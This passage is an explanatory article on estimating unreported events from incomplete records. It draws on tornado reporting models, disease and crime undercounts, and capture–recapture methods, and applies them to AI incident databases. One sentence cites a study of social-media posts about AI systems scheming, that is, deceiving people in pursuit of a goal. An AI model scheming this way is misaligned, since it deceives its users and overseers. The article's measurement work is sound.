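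A straight line doesn't describe the growth in reporting very well either. Schaefer, Schneider and Kay found marked jumps in the record, which they attribute to social changes such as the spread of mobile phones. They put the average increase since 1950 at about 23 reports a year, well above Verbout and colleagues' figure for a period that started four years later. Verbout and colleagues expected the growth to level off and said the line might be only a temporary solution. They seem to have been right, since Elsner, Jagger and Fricker (2016) found in *Statistical Models for Tornado Climatology* that the upward trend across 24 states appeared to have reversed around 2005.

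The method's most serious limitation is that it can't show whether tornadoes have become more common. It assumes that changes in reporting caused the whole trend and removes that trend, so the adjusted series is flat by construction. Meteorologists had some grounds for this assumption, because the count of tornadoes rated F1 or stronger had hardly changed.

Analysts have no such grounds for attributing the whole trend in AI incidents to reporting. The number of people using AI has grown enormously, and some of the growth in incidents is almost certainly real. Fitting a line to the AIID's annual totals and attributing the slope to reporting would remove the increase that people want to explain. A fitted trend could help with a narrower question, such as whether incidents in the month after a product launch exceeded what the recent trend would predict. An analyst would still have to rule out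 a burst of press attention to the launch as the cause.

### Comparing reports with the weather

Tornadoes tend to form when the air is unstable, so that warm, moist air keeps rising, and wind shear is strong. Wind shear is a change in the wind's speed or direction with height, and it helps the rising air rotate. Weather instruments record these conditions whether or not anyone sees a tornado. If tornado reports in a place increase but these conditions don't become more common, better reporting becomes a more likely explanation.

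Meteorologists have compared tornado reports with an index that combines instability, wind shear and the height of the cloud base. They took the index's highest value for each day at points across the country and added up these values for each year from 1979 to 2017. The annual totals account for 44 per cent of the variance in annual tornado reports. In August, the index accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in monthly reports.

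Regional trends are more informative than the national total. Both the index and the reports declined in parts of Texas and Oklahoma, and both increased in parts of Mississippi, Alabama and Tennessee. Changes in reporting alone probably couldn't produce the same pattern in the index, which is based on measurements that don't depend on witnesses. Pielke lists this eastward shift among the changes that might be related to greenhouse gases, but its cause remains unclear. In Kansas, reports increased but the index stayed level or fell. Storm chasers might have reported more of the tornadoes there, or the index might be missing something about Kansas storms.

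Scientific American's *Extreme Tornado Outbreaks Are Becoming More Extreme* describes a similar comparison by Michael Tippett, Chiara Lepore and Joel Cohen. They estimated that an outbreak with a one-in-five chance of occurring in a given year had about 40 tornadoes in 1965 and 80 in 2015. Wind shear had changed in a way that fitted this trend, but instability had not. The match with wind shear is evidence that the trend is real, but it is weaker evidence than if the researchers had predicted it, because they had expected instability to be responsible.

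NOAA warns that indices of favourable storm conditions overestimate how often severe storms occur, because something still has to set off the storm. It also warns that trends in these indices can differ between datasets.

The AI equivalent of favourable weather might be the number of people using a system together with its failure rate in standard tests. An analyst could check whether recorded incidents rise and fall with these two measures. News coverage doesn't affect test results, but the number of users is a less suitable measure because more users also means more people who might report an incident. The link between conditions and harm is also less stable than it is for tornadoes. Wind shear has the same physical effect on a storm as it did in 1979, but developers change their models every few months, and a new safeguard may make a failure that was dangerous in one product harmless in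 the next.

### Looking for missing weak tornadoes

Weak tornadoes are much more common than strong ones. In the better records, the number in each class is a roughly constant fraction, *r*, of the number in the class below, so the counts form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, sloping down from F0 to F5. If the counts at the weak end fall below that line, the record is probably missing weak tornadoes.

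Brooks and Doswell compared records from several countries and found two typical values of *r*. It was about 36 per cent in places where most tornadoes come from supercells (large rotating thunderstorms), such as the central and eastern United States. It was about 10 per cent in places where other kinds of storm dominate, such as Florida. The US national record had come closer to a straight line as reporting improved.

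The French record had far too few weak tornadoes and closely resembled the American record before 1950. American reports had since increased sevenfold, so Brooks and Doswell inferred that France was recording only about 15 per cent of its tornadoes, or three out of some 20 a year. They could roughly check this estimate against the number of violent tornadoes, those rated F4 or F5. With 20 tornadoes a year, France should have a violent one every five to ten years, and it had recorded four in 33 years, or about one every eight years.

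NSSL's *Tornado Reports by Damage Class* (2005) uses the same reasoning to estimate how many tornadoes occur in the United States. It assumes that reports of F3 to F5 tornadoes are reasonably complete and estimates the number of weaker tornadoes from those reports, using an *r* of 27 per cent, a mixture of the two types. This gives 1,600 to 2,200 tornadoes a year. According to Pielke, Americans recorded more than 1,900 in 2025, which is within that range, though the year was unusually active.

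The estimate is very sensitive to *r*. If every class is *r* times the size of the one below, F3+ tornadoes make up about *r*³ of the total, so dividing their number by *r*³ gives the total. With 35 F3+ tornadoes in a year, the total is about 1,800 if *r* is 27 per cent, 750 if it is 36 per cent and 35,000 if it is 10 per cent. A change in the kinds of storm that produce tornadoes could change *r* and so look like a change in reporting.

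Rating errors can also make the record look short of weak tornadoes. In an example from Brooks and Doswell, the true counts are 1,000 F0, 400 F1 and 160 F2 tornadoes, and surveyors rate 10 per cent of them one class too high and 10 per cent one class too low. F0 is the lowest class, so it gains tornadoes only from F1, and it loses more than it gains. The record ends up with 940 F0, 436 F1, 168 F2 and 16 F3 tornadoes, even though every tornado was reported. The check can also miss real underreporting. If people miss the same share of every class, the slope stays the same and the record looks complete.

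Researchers could sort AI incidents into minor, serious and fatal, and treat a shortage of minor ones as a sign of under-reporting. News fatigue would produce that kind of shortage. But we have no reason to expect the same ratio of minor to more severe incidents for all AI harms. Voice-cloning fraud can ruin thousands of people without killing anyone, whereas a driverless car may scratch a bumper or kill a pedestrian. In a database that contains both, the ratio would change with the mix of cases.

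The check is more likely to work for driverless cars alone, provided that some city or company keeps a complete record of even the smallest collisions. That record would supply the normal ratio of minor to serious crashes, so a shortage of minor crashes elsewhere would suggest underreporting. The record would be an anchor, an outside measurement or assumption that fixes the reporting probability for one part of the data so that researchers can estimate the rest. NSSL's anchor is the assumption that strong tornadoes rarely go unrecorded, but Potvin and colleagues' work on tornadoes whose strength was underrated gives some reason to doubt it.

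## How can the unreported share be estimated?

To correct a count for unreported events, an analyst needs to know the reporting probability, which can't be worked out from the count alone. Forty recorded incidents could be all of 40, a tenth of 400 or a hundredth of 4,000, because the true number multiplied by the reporting probability is 40 in each case. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Different explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more of that data can't show which one is right.

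Past a certain point, a bigger database doesn't help separate the true incident rate from the reporting probability. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, demonstrated this using simulated counts with known true values. As they added observations, their estimate of the product of the rate and the probability kept getting more precise, but their separate estimates of the two stopped improving. From then on, the split between them depended on the researchers' initial assumptions.

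Assuming nothing about the reporting probability doesn't work either. Bradshaw and Blei cite earlier research in which statisticians treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The expected true count came out infinite, because a reporting probability close to zero is compatible with almost any number of unseen events. The estimate therefore needs an anchor, meaning information from outside the record.

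### Using cities as the anchor

In 2019, Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*, estimated how many tornadoes were missing from the American record. They assumed that people report every tornado in densely populated places, and compared other places with these to estimate how many tornadoes went unreported. A city and the farmland around it have similar weather. If the city has 10 recorded tornadoes, an equal area of farmland has 4, and the city's record is complete, then people probably reported about 40 per cent of the farmland's tornadoes.

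The full model makes this comparison across most of the central United States at once. Potvin and colleagues published an improved version in 2022 that covers 1975 to 2018.

The researchers divided a square 1,800 km on each side into 10-km cells, leaving out a corner that overlaps the Great Lakes. On average, a cell contains about one recorded tornado in the whole 44 years. A single cell therefore reveals very little, and the method relies on comparing thousands of them. For cell *i*, the model is

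average of C_i = λ_i × p_i

where C_i is the recorded count, λ_i is the expected number of tornadoes that really occurred there, and p_i is the reporting probability.

The actual count varies around this average according to a negative binomial distribution. One storm system can produce dozens of tornadoes in a day, so counts are more scattered than under the simpler Poisson distribution, which assumes that tornadoes strike independently and has a variance equal to its mean. The negative binomial allows for this extra scatter with a parameter, α. If the mean is *m*, the variance is *m* + *m*²/α, so a small α means strong clustering.

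The reporting probability depends on how many people live in the cell:

p_i = p_min + (1 − p_min) × exp(−b × x_i)

Here, x_i measures how far the cell's population density falls below a threshold, in tenfold steps. It is 0 at or above the threshold, 1 at a tenth of the threshold and 2 at a hundredth. The parameter *b* controls how quickly reporting declines, and p_min is a floor, since people report some tornadoes even in nearly empty areas. The formula is anchored at x_i = 0, where the reporting probability is exactly 100 per cent.

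Potvin and colleagues' fitted model has a threshold of about 100 people per square kilometre and a floor of 26 per cent. The table uses those two values and an invented *b* of 1.

| People per square kilometre | x_i | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 30% |

The last part of the model describes the tornadoes themselves:

λ_i = exp(β₀ + ω_i)

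β₀ sets the general level for the whole region, and ω_i raises or lowers it in areas where tornadoes are more or less common. Potvin and colleagues constructed ω_i so that it could not follow the pattern of population density. Otherwise, a shortage of recorded tornadoes in empty country could have come from either p_i or ω_i, and the original ambiguity would have returned. The price is another assumption: if tornadoes really did strike populated areas more often, the model would treat that as better reporting.

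The method is Bayesian. The researchers gave each unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Software combined the priors with the recorded counts. Most priors were broad, but the calculation converged reliably only when the prior for the threshold was narrow.

### How many tornadoes the record misses

Potvin and colleagues estimated that the record contains fewer than half of the region's tornadoes. They fitted the model to all tornadoes together and then to each class separately.

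| Tornadoes | Recorded per year | Estimated per year (90% interval) | Share recorded (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 680 | 1,544 (1,440–1,648) | 45% (42–48%) |
| F0 | 349 | 691 (626–756) | 53% (47–57%) |
| F1 | 220 | 562 (510–619) | 39% (35–42%) |
| F2+ | 111 | 329 (248–428) | 34% (25–42%) |

The 2019 version, which covered a slightly shorter period, also gave an overall figure of about 45 per cent. Reporting fell quickly with distance from cities. People reported over 90 per cent of the tornadoes within 5 km of a city of more than 100,000 people, but less than 70 per cent of those 20 to 25 km away.

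The intervals are narrow because they are calculated as if the model's structure were correct. Checking the model against recorded counts does not remove doubt about that structure, because the counts test only the product of λ and p. When Potvin and colleagues held back parts of the map and predicted the counts there, the 2019 version of the model explained about 16 per cent of the variation between 10-km cells, 73 per cent at a scale of 50 km and over 90 per cent at 100 km. These are good results for such noisy data, but the predictions were just as accurate without the anchor.

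In 2019, Potvin and colleagues had to choose the floor on reporting probability themselves, because floors of 20, 25 and 30 per cent fitted the data about equally well. They chose 30 per cent because the western plains are flat, open and popular with storm chasers, so a lower figure seemed implausible. With a floor of 20 per cent, or none at all, the estimated centre of tornado activity moved markedly west. The overall reporting probability was less sensitive, changing by only a few percentage points under other reasonable settings, such as a different threshold.

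Earlier studies of Canadian tornadoes had found that reporting was complete once population density reached only 6 or 7 people per square kilometre. Potvin and colleagues saw no obvious reason why Canadians would report tornadoes so much better, and suspected that the Canadian models had failed to separate reporting from true frequency. This error would matter because a model with too low a threshold uses places with unreported tornadoes as its baseline for complete reporting, and so underestimates the true count everywhere.

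Researchers can also search for unreported tornadoes. The Northern Tornadoes Project investigates storm damage across Canada, and Western University (2022) reported that it verified 100 tornadoes in 2021, raising the verified count by 170 per cent. If 100 is the new total, Canada would have verified only about 37 without the project. The researchers also examine satellite images of 2.91 million square kilometres of tornado-prone forest. According to Western University (2024), this search found 15 tornadoes in 2023 that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

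A search like this requires no assumption about cities, but it works only where the damage stays visible. An equivalent study for AI would examine a random sample of chatbot conversations or automated decisions for harm, then check how many of the harmful cases had reached a public database. The sample would have to be very large if harm were rare.

### Missed or underrated?

The record contains a smaller share of strong tornadoes than of weak ones, even though strong ones are easier to notice, because surveyors tend to underrate strong tornadoes in open country. The 34 per cent in the table therefore combines the probability that someone reports a strong tornado with the probability that a surveyor then rates it F2 or higher. People might report 90 per cent of strong tornadoes and surveyors might rate 38 per cent of those F2 or higher, or the two figures might be reversed. The model can't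 separate the two probabilities because both are lower where fewer people live.

Many of the 218 "missing" strong tornadoes a year are therefore in the record, rated as F0 or F1. They also inflate the F0 count, so 53 per cent probably overstates the share of F0 tornadoes that people report.

Underrating appears to be common. The average rating of recorded tornadoes falls sharply as population density drops from about 10 people per square kilometre to 0.1. If unreported tornadoes were the only problem, the average should be higher in remote areas, because the weak ones there would escape notice. Surveyors probably underrate some tornadoes in cities too, since full reporting doesn't guarantee correct ratings. Potvin and colleagues therefore regard 329 a year as a lower estimate, and radar measurements of tornado winds support this view.

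Anderson, Wikle and colleagues (2007) encountered this problem earlier, in *Population influences on tornado reports in the United States*. They expected reports of F2 to F5 tornadoes to depend less on population density than reports of F0 and F1 tornadoes. This was true around Atlanta, Champaign in Illinois and Des Moines in Iowa, but the opposite was true in Oklahoma. They suggested that surveyors had rated strong tornadoes in rural Oklahoma as F0 or F1. Anyone who had used strong tornadoes as an anchor there, because they are hard to miss, would have underestimated how many occurred.

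A serious AI incident is counted only if someone reports it and the report contains enough detail for an editor to recognise that the harm was serious. A low count could therefore reflect missing reports or reports with too little detail.

### Why trends are harder to estimate

Potvin and colleagues also wanted to know whether tornadoes had become more common. They added terms to the model that let the reporting probability change over time, but found the results inadequate. One term multiplied the reporting probability everywhere by the same growth factor, exp(b₂ × (year − 1996)). With this term, the estimated reporting probability in the most populous cells was well below 100 per cent in the early years, which is unlikely, and well above 100 per cent in the later years, which is impossible.

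A more basic difficulty was that the recorded count depends on λ × p, so the growth factor can multiply either λ or p without changing the predicted counts. When Potvin and colleagues moved it from p to λ, the true number of tornadoes appeared to have nearly doubled since 1975.

They therefore dropped the growth terms and fitted the original model separately to each five-year window. The threshold drifted from window to window, and the other estimates drifted with it, so they fixed the threshold at its value for the full period. The estimated reporting probability roughly doubled between 1975 and 2018, with no increase in the last 10 to 15 years. The total number of tornadoes showed no significant trend. These separate fits are better evidence than a fitted reporting trend because they could have revealed a real change.

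The method works in every time window only if people in densely populated areas reported practically all tornadoes in the 1970s as well as in the 2010s. The dates of the reports give this assumption some support. In the most densely populated areas, the average date was very close to the middle of the period, so reports there had not grown much. Elsewhere, the average date was later, between 1998 and 2000. Reporting in cities could have improved a lot without changing this pattern only if the true number of city tornadoes fell at about the same rate.

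People usually most want to know the trend in AI incidents, so an estimate of the reported share for a single year is of limited use. If a thorough investigation established that the AIID recorded 10 per cent of some kind of harm in 2024, researchers could correct the count for that year, but a rise in recorded incidents in 2025 could still come from more harm or better reporting.

Analysts can't assume they know whether the share of incidents that gets reported is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that act on their own, describes growing public attention as increasing the number of incidents that reach the AIID and news fatigue as reducing it. The paper suggests that news fatigue has a much stronger effect, but presents this as a suspicion. If it is correct, harm has grown faster than the database.

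### Starting from an expert estimate

If no place has a complete record, researchers can instead use an outside estimate of the average reporting probability. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) did this for tuberculosis in Brazil. The recorded cases covered 557 districts from 2012 to 2014, and no district's count could be assumed complete, so the paper used World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that Brazil had detected 91, 84 and 87 per cent of its cases in those three years.

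Stoner and colleagues turned these figures into a prior. They converted the reporting probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and gave the average of this quantity across districts a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6. This means they considered a reporting probability of about 88 per cent most plausible and thought it very probably lay between 70 and 96 per cent.

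The WHO's margins of error implied a standard deviation of only 0.4. Stoner and colleagues increased it because, in tests on simulated data, a confident but badly wrong prior produced intervals that too often missed the true counts. A vaguer prior gives less precise estimates, but its intervals are more likely to contain the true counts when the expert is wrong.

The prior set the general level of reporting, and the data helped show how reporting differed between districts. The researchers used the share of patients who began treatment within a day as a proxy for how well a local tuberculosis programme was resourced. Where this share was under 10 per cent, cases were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as where it exceeded 90 per cent. Overall, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

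Stoner and colleagues had to decide which variables affected the disease and which affected reporting. They put unemployment, for example, in the part of the model for true cases, and prompt treatment in the part for reporting. When they deliberately swapped two such variables in a simulation, the corrected counts were worse than if they had left both out.

A serious obstacle for AI is that the most obvious variables, such as the number of users, affect both how often incidents occur and how often they are reported. Press interest makes an incident more likely to reach a database, but a wave of serious harm also attracts the press.

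Bradshaw and Blei applied a similar method to reports of sexual assault at 1,973 American colleges, which rose by nearly 50 per cent between 2014 and 2018 while student numbers hardly changed. They took priors for the number of assaults and the reporting probability from a national survey that asks people about crimes they did not report to the police. They estimated that the share of assaults reported rose from 17.3 to 24.2 per cent, while the number of assaults stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 students. They concluded that better reporting was a more likely explanation for the rise in reports than an increase in assaults.

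That may well be right, but the priors already favoured it. They allowed the number of assaults at a college to vary from its usual level by about 10 per cent in a typical year, and the odds that a victim would report by about 65 per cent. When the data can't separate two explanations, the model attributes most of a change to whichever factor the priors allow to vary more. An analyst of AI incidents who expected stable harm rates and volatile reporting would get the same kind of answer.

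Where complete records exist, they are better than expert opinion. In Stoner and colleagues' simulations, knowing that some counts were complete reduced uncertainty more than tightening the prior did. For AI, such records may exist only inside companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) examined posts on the social network X for cases of scheming, in which an AI system appears to deceive people in pursuit of a goal. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

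### Learning from repeated reports

Repeated reports of the same event can sometimes replace an anchor. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied problems, such as fallen trees, that residents report to city authorities in New York and Chicago. They proved that a list of distinct problems isn't enough to separate how often trees fall from how readily people report them. Duplicate reports make it possible to separate the two under certain conditions.

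The first report establishes that there is a fallen tree. Liu and colleagues then count the further reports that arrive before the city inspects it:

reporting rate = total further reports ÷ total waiting time

Suppose 100 fallen trees each wait five days for an inspection and receive 50 further reports in total. That is 50 reports in 500 tree-days, or 0.1 per tree per day, so the first report of a fallen tree takes ten days on average. The chance that nobody reports a fallen tree within 20 days is exp(−0.1 × 20), or about 14 per cent. In real data, Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of people in Queens, after allowing for the type of problem.

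The AIID also keeps several reports for many incidents, but these violate the calculation's assumption that reports arrive independently and at a steady rate. Journalists follow up each other's stories, so a first article makes a second more likely. Volunteers also stop adding articles when they lose interest, as one of them told Richards and colleagues. The number of articles about a famous chatbot case is therefore a poor guide to how many similar cases were never reported.

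### Comparing a watched sector with an unwatched one

The tornado researchers' use of cities suggests another way to estimate unreported AI incidents, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose regulators watch one sector so closely that every AI incident is recorded. That sector has 40 recorded incidents per 100 units of exposure, where a unit might be a million automated decisions. A second sector gets little scrutiny and has 30 recorded incidents per 300 units.

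The two sectors have recorded rates of 0.4 and 0.1 incidents per unit. If AI is equally harmful in both, the second sector should have had 0.4 × 300 = 120 incidents. The record contains 30 of them, so the reporting probability is 25 per cent.

That figure depends entirely on the assumption of equal harm rates. The recorded rate is the harm rate times the reporting probability, *h* × *p*, so dividing one sector's rate by the other's and rearranging gives

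p₂ = (0.1 / 0.4) × p₁ × (h₁ / h₂)

where 1 stands for the watched sector and 2 for the unwatched one. The table keeps p₁ at 100 per cent and changes the harm rate in the unwatched sector.

| Harm rate in the unwatched sector | Incidents that happened | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the watched sector's | 30 | 100% |
| Half | 60 | 50% |
| The same | 120 | 25% |
| Twice | 240 | 12.5% |

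The same 30 recorded incidents could be all the incidents that occurred or only an eighth of them. The watched sector, which serves as the anchor, may also have incomplete records. If it records only 80 per cent of its incidents, the estimated share recorded in the unwatched sector falls from 25 to 20 per cent, even if both sectors have the same harm rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that the harm rates are equal. Mengesha and colleagues list regulated sectors and fashionable domains among the places where AI incidents are most likely to be recorded in a database. Governments tend to regulate activities they consider dangerous, so the watched sector may have a higher harm rate, in which case 25 per cent is too low. But regulation is also meant to prevent harm, and if it works, the watched sector may have a lower one, making 25 per cent too high.

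A fairer comparison would use the same AI product, doing the same job for similar people, in two places with different levels of scrutiny. Legally required reports might provide the data for the place with more scrutiny.

The assumption can also be weaker if the analyst only wants to know how reporting has changed. For example, the watched sector might again have 40 incidents per 100 units the next year, while the unwatched sector has 60 per 300. If the ratio of the two harm rates is the same as before, and the watched sector's record is still complete, reporting in the unwatched sector has doubled. The analyst doesn't need to know the ratio. But a new product in only one sector could change it, and then the doubling might reflect a real increase in harm.

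### Giving a range when there is no anchor

Without a credible anchor, an analyst can still work out which conclusions are possible under stated limits. To study whether harm rises with the degree of automation, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which give a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

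The same reasoning applies to trends. The AIID's count for 2025 was 1.55 times its count for 2024. If the reporting probability rose or fell by a factor of no more than 1.25, then, leaving chance aside, the number of harmful events grew by between 24 and 94 per cent. If the reporting probability could have doubled or halved, the change in harmful events could be anything from a fall of more than a fifth to a tripling. To conclude that harmful events increased at all, an analyst would have to show that the reporting probability rose by less than 55 per cent.

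## Can overlapping records reveal incidents that none of them holds?

A second list of the same events can sometimes take the place of an anchor. If two people compile lists independently and find mostly the same incidents, they have probably found most of them. The less the lists overlap, the more incidents are probably missing from both. Capture–recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total. Ecologists use it to count animals, and *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a fish pond. A researcher nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and casts the net again. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

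### How overlap gives a total

Suppose that list A contains n₁ incidents, list B contains n₂, and m incidents are on both. List A has found m of list B's n₂ incidents, so m / n₂ is an estimate of list A's reporting probability. Dividing n₁ by that probability gives the total:

total ≈ n₁ ÷ (m / n₂) = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 are on both. List A contains 20 per cent of list B's incidents, so it probably contains about 20 per cent of all incidents, which would put the total at about 1,000.

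| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not on list A | 240 | 560 (estimated) | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two lists together hold 440 different incidents, and the other 560 are on neither. Chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 90 in either direction, and the uncertainty grows quickly as the overlap shrinks. If only 6 incidents were on both lists, the estimate would be 10,000, and one more match would lower it to about 8,600.

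The formula works only if both lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period, and if the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same event. It also assumes independence, meaning that an incident on list A is as likely as any other to be on list B.

Police killings in the United States come fairly close to these conditions. Pacific Standard's *How Many People Are Really Killed by Police in the United States?* reports that for 2015, *The Guardian* listed 1,086 deaths compiled from news reports, the national system of death certificates had 523, and 487 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 1,166 deaths. The two lists together held 1,122, so by this estimate about 44 deaths were missing from both, and *The Guardian*'s list included 93 per cent of the total. Independence is more plausible here than it would be for two lists of news stories, because journalists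 and the officials who fill in death certificates work separately.

### When both lists read the same newspapers

Now suppose that the true total is 2,000. Independent lists of 200 and 300 would share only 200 × 300 / 2,000 = 30 incidents. But the two editors read the same newspapers, so their lists share 60. The formula again gives 1,000, so the analyst concludes that the lists hold 44 per cent of all incidents, when they actually hold 22 per cent.

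More generally, if incidents on list A are *k* times as likely as the average incident to be on list B, the estimate is the true total divided by *k*. The two lists can't determine *k*, because a total of 1,000 with *k* = 1 and a total of 2,000 with *k* = 2 predict the same overlap. This is the non-identifiability problem again, and the anchor is the assumption that *k* equals 1. If the editors avoided each other's stories, *k* would be below 1 and the estimate would be too high.

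Lists can overlap too much even if their editors share no sources, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Say that 400 of the 2,000 incidents are conspicuous and 1,600 are obscure, and that each editor independently records half of the conspicuous ones and 5 per cent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 200 conspicuous and 80 obscure incidents, and the lists share 100 conspicuous and 4 obscure ones. The formula gives 280 × 280 / 104, or about 754 incidents instead of 2,000.

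This unevenness is common in records of violence and protest. *Unreported Realities* cites research showing that the press is more likely to report large protests than small ones, and violent events than peaceful ones. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, discuss a US government estimate that 28 per cent of police homicides were on neither of two official lists. The estimate assumed that the lists were independent. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) thought the resulting total was probably too low, because lists of homicides tend to contain well-known victims and killings that happened in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses.

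One remedy is to apply the formula to each kind of incident separately. In the invented example, this gives exactly the right totals, 400 conspicuous incidents and 80 × 80 / 4 = 1,600 obscure ones. But the second figure depends on only four matches, and one more would lower it to 1,280.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao showed how to get a minimum when some incidents are easier to find than others. If *t* lists together hold *D* different incidents, with f₁ of them on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, then

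total ≥ D + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For example, three lists might hold 440 different incidents, of which 330 are on one list, 90 on two and 20 on all three. The minimum number of missing incidents is (2/3) × 330² / 180, or about 403, so the total is at least 843. The formula uses only the incidents on one or two lists because they are the most like those that nobody recorded. Its result equals the expected number missing if every incident is equally easy to find, and is too low if some are easier to find than others.

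Chao's formula again gives 754 for the 2,000 incidents of two kinds. That figure is correct as a minimum, but it is well under half the true total.

Chao's bound still assumes that a given incident has the same chance of appearing on each list. With the original lists of 200 and 300, it gives 1,042 instead of 1,000 because one list is larger than the other. If editors copy from each other, the result is too low, but it is still a valid minimum. Missed matches are a more serious problem because they can push the supposed minimum above the true total. If the analyst overlooks 20 of the 60 incidents that lists A and B share, the simple formula gives 1,500 instead of 1,000, and Chao's bound rises too.

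With three or more lists, analysts can also allow for some dependence between them. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes log-linear models, which can include a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would predict. Three lists divide the recorded incidents into seven groups, such as those on A alone or on A and C but not B. The seven counts are enough to estimate the total, the size of each list and the three pairwise terms, but not to test for a pattern involving all three lists, so the analyst has to assume that none exists.

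### What happened with records of conflict

The Social Conflict in Africa Database covers 47 countries and draws on two news agencies, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. Since 2012 its compilers have noted which agency reported each event. According to Cook and colleagues, Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan treated the agencies' reports as two lists in a 2015 article and estimated that 24 per cent of social conflict events went unreported. Cook and colleagues used the same formula to estimate that 14 per cent of acts of repression by governments and their supporters went unreported.

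If the two agencies were equally thorough, a figure of 24 per cent would mean that each missed about half of all events, since 0.49 × 0.49 is 0.24. The true figure is probably higher, because both agencies are likely to notice the largest and most violent events.

To compare repression across countries, Cook and colleagues built a model in which two news agencies' chances of missing an event could vary. Both agencies missed less repression in countries about which they published more ordinary news. Repression in rich countries had been more likely to make the news, so the uncorrected data showed no less repression there than in poorer countries. After the correction, richer countries had significantly less.

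*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses a database that is more like the AIID. The Missing Migrants Project, run by the UN's migration agency, gathers reports of deaths from many sources. Its records for 2014 to 2025 contain 1,562 fatal incidents on this route. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources into four types (intergovernmental organisations, governments, charities and the media) and treated each type as a list. Their model divides incidents into groups that differ in how deadly they are and how likely each type of source is to report them. They assume that the four types report independently within each group.

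They estimated that between 2,200 and 2,591 fatal incidents had occurred, so the database held 60 to 71 per cent of them. It held a somewhat larger share of the deaths, 66 to 85 per cent, because small incidents were easier to miss. An incident with few deaths had about a 60 per cent chance of being recorded, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for larger ones. An earlier study that treated sources as independent had estimated that 78 per cent of incidents were recorded. That study covered all the European Union's borders since 1993, so dependence between sources is only one possible reason for the difference.

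The model also gives a reporting probability for each year, which researchers would need to study trends in AI harm. This probability stayed fairly level, even though the project's main source shifted from the media to intergovernmental organisations. Zens and Sigman think two changes may have offset each other: large incidents became more likely to be recorded, but incidents were getting smaller.

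One team compiled all four lists. If it learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency, it may not have noted a newspaper report of the same shipwreck. Zens and Sigman acknowledge that a missing media source therefore doesn't prove that the media missed the event. They assume that the team recorded at least one source of each type whenever one existed, which they consider more plausible than assuming that it recorded every article.

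Another approach is to compare a news-based record with one that doesn't depend on the news. For *Media Coverage of Violent Deaths in Iraq* (2008), students asked residents to describe the ten violent deaths closest to their homes since the 2003 invasion. They then looked for these deaths in Iraq Body Count, a record compiled from English-language media. Baghdad residents described 161 deaths. The record contained 39 of them, may have contained another 13, and definitely lacked 61.

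The study concluded that the press had missed between 68 and 76 per cent of violent deaths. The range depends on whether the 13 possible matches count as reported, and both ends count the other 48 uncertain deaths as missing. Leaving out every uncertain case gives 100 deaths, of which the press missed 61 per cent. The sample was small and far from random, but no reasonable treatment of the uncertain cases makes the news record nearly complete.

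In Afghanistan, too, international news missed most deadly events. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), Nils Weidmann found that it had reported only 28.5 per cent of those that insurgents initiated in 2008. These figures are much worse than the African estimate, which could be partly because wartime Baghdad and rural Afghanistan were unusually hard places to report from. But comparing two news agencies' reports can't reveal much about events that neither agency had any chance of covering.

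### Repeat reports and silent neighbours

Repeat reports of one event can serve as a second list, as in Liu and colleagues' study of fallen trees, but only if the reports are independent. News reports often aren't, because reprints of a story all come from a single discovery of the event. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021), which collected stories from 3,410 news sources, found that many articles often cover the same protest, partly because local newspapers reprint agency stories.

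Report counts in the AIID are a poor fit for Chao's formula, which would treat each report as a separate sighting and use the number of incidents with one report and the number with two. The database averaged almost five reports per incident in March 2025, but Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports. The number of reports then depends largely on how long that person kept looking.

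Suppose that 100 incidents have one report and 50 have two. With many possible reports per incident, the factor (t − 1) / t is close to 1, so the estimate is that at least 100² / (2 × 50) = 100 incidents are missing. A volunteer then finds a second article for 50 of the incidents that had only one. Now 50 incidents have one report and 100 have two, so the estimate falls to about 13, even though the volunteer has learned nothing about missing incidents.

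An incident also accumulates reports as people react to it. One of the most heavily reported cases in the AIID concerns fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school. After the first reports, journalists covered the parents' demands, the police investigation and proposals for new laws. British outlets began covering the story after the local council acknowledged it. These articles show how far the controversy spread, but not how many schools had similar cases that never became public.

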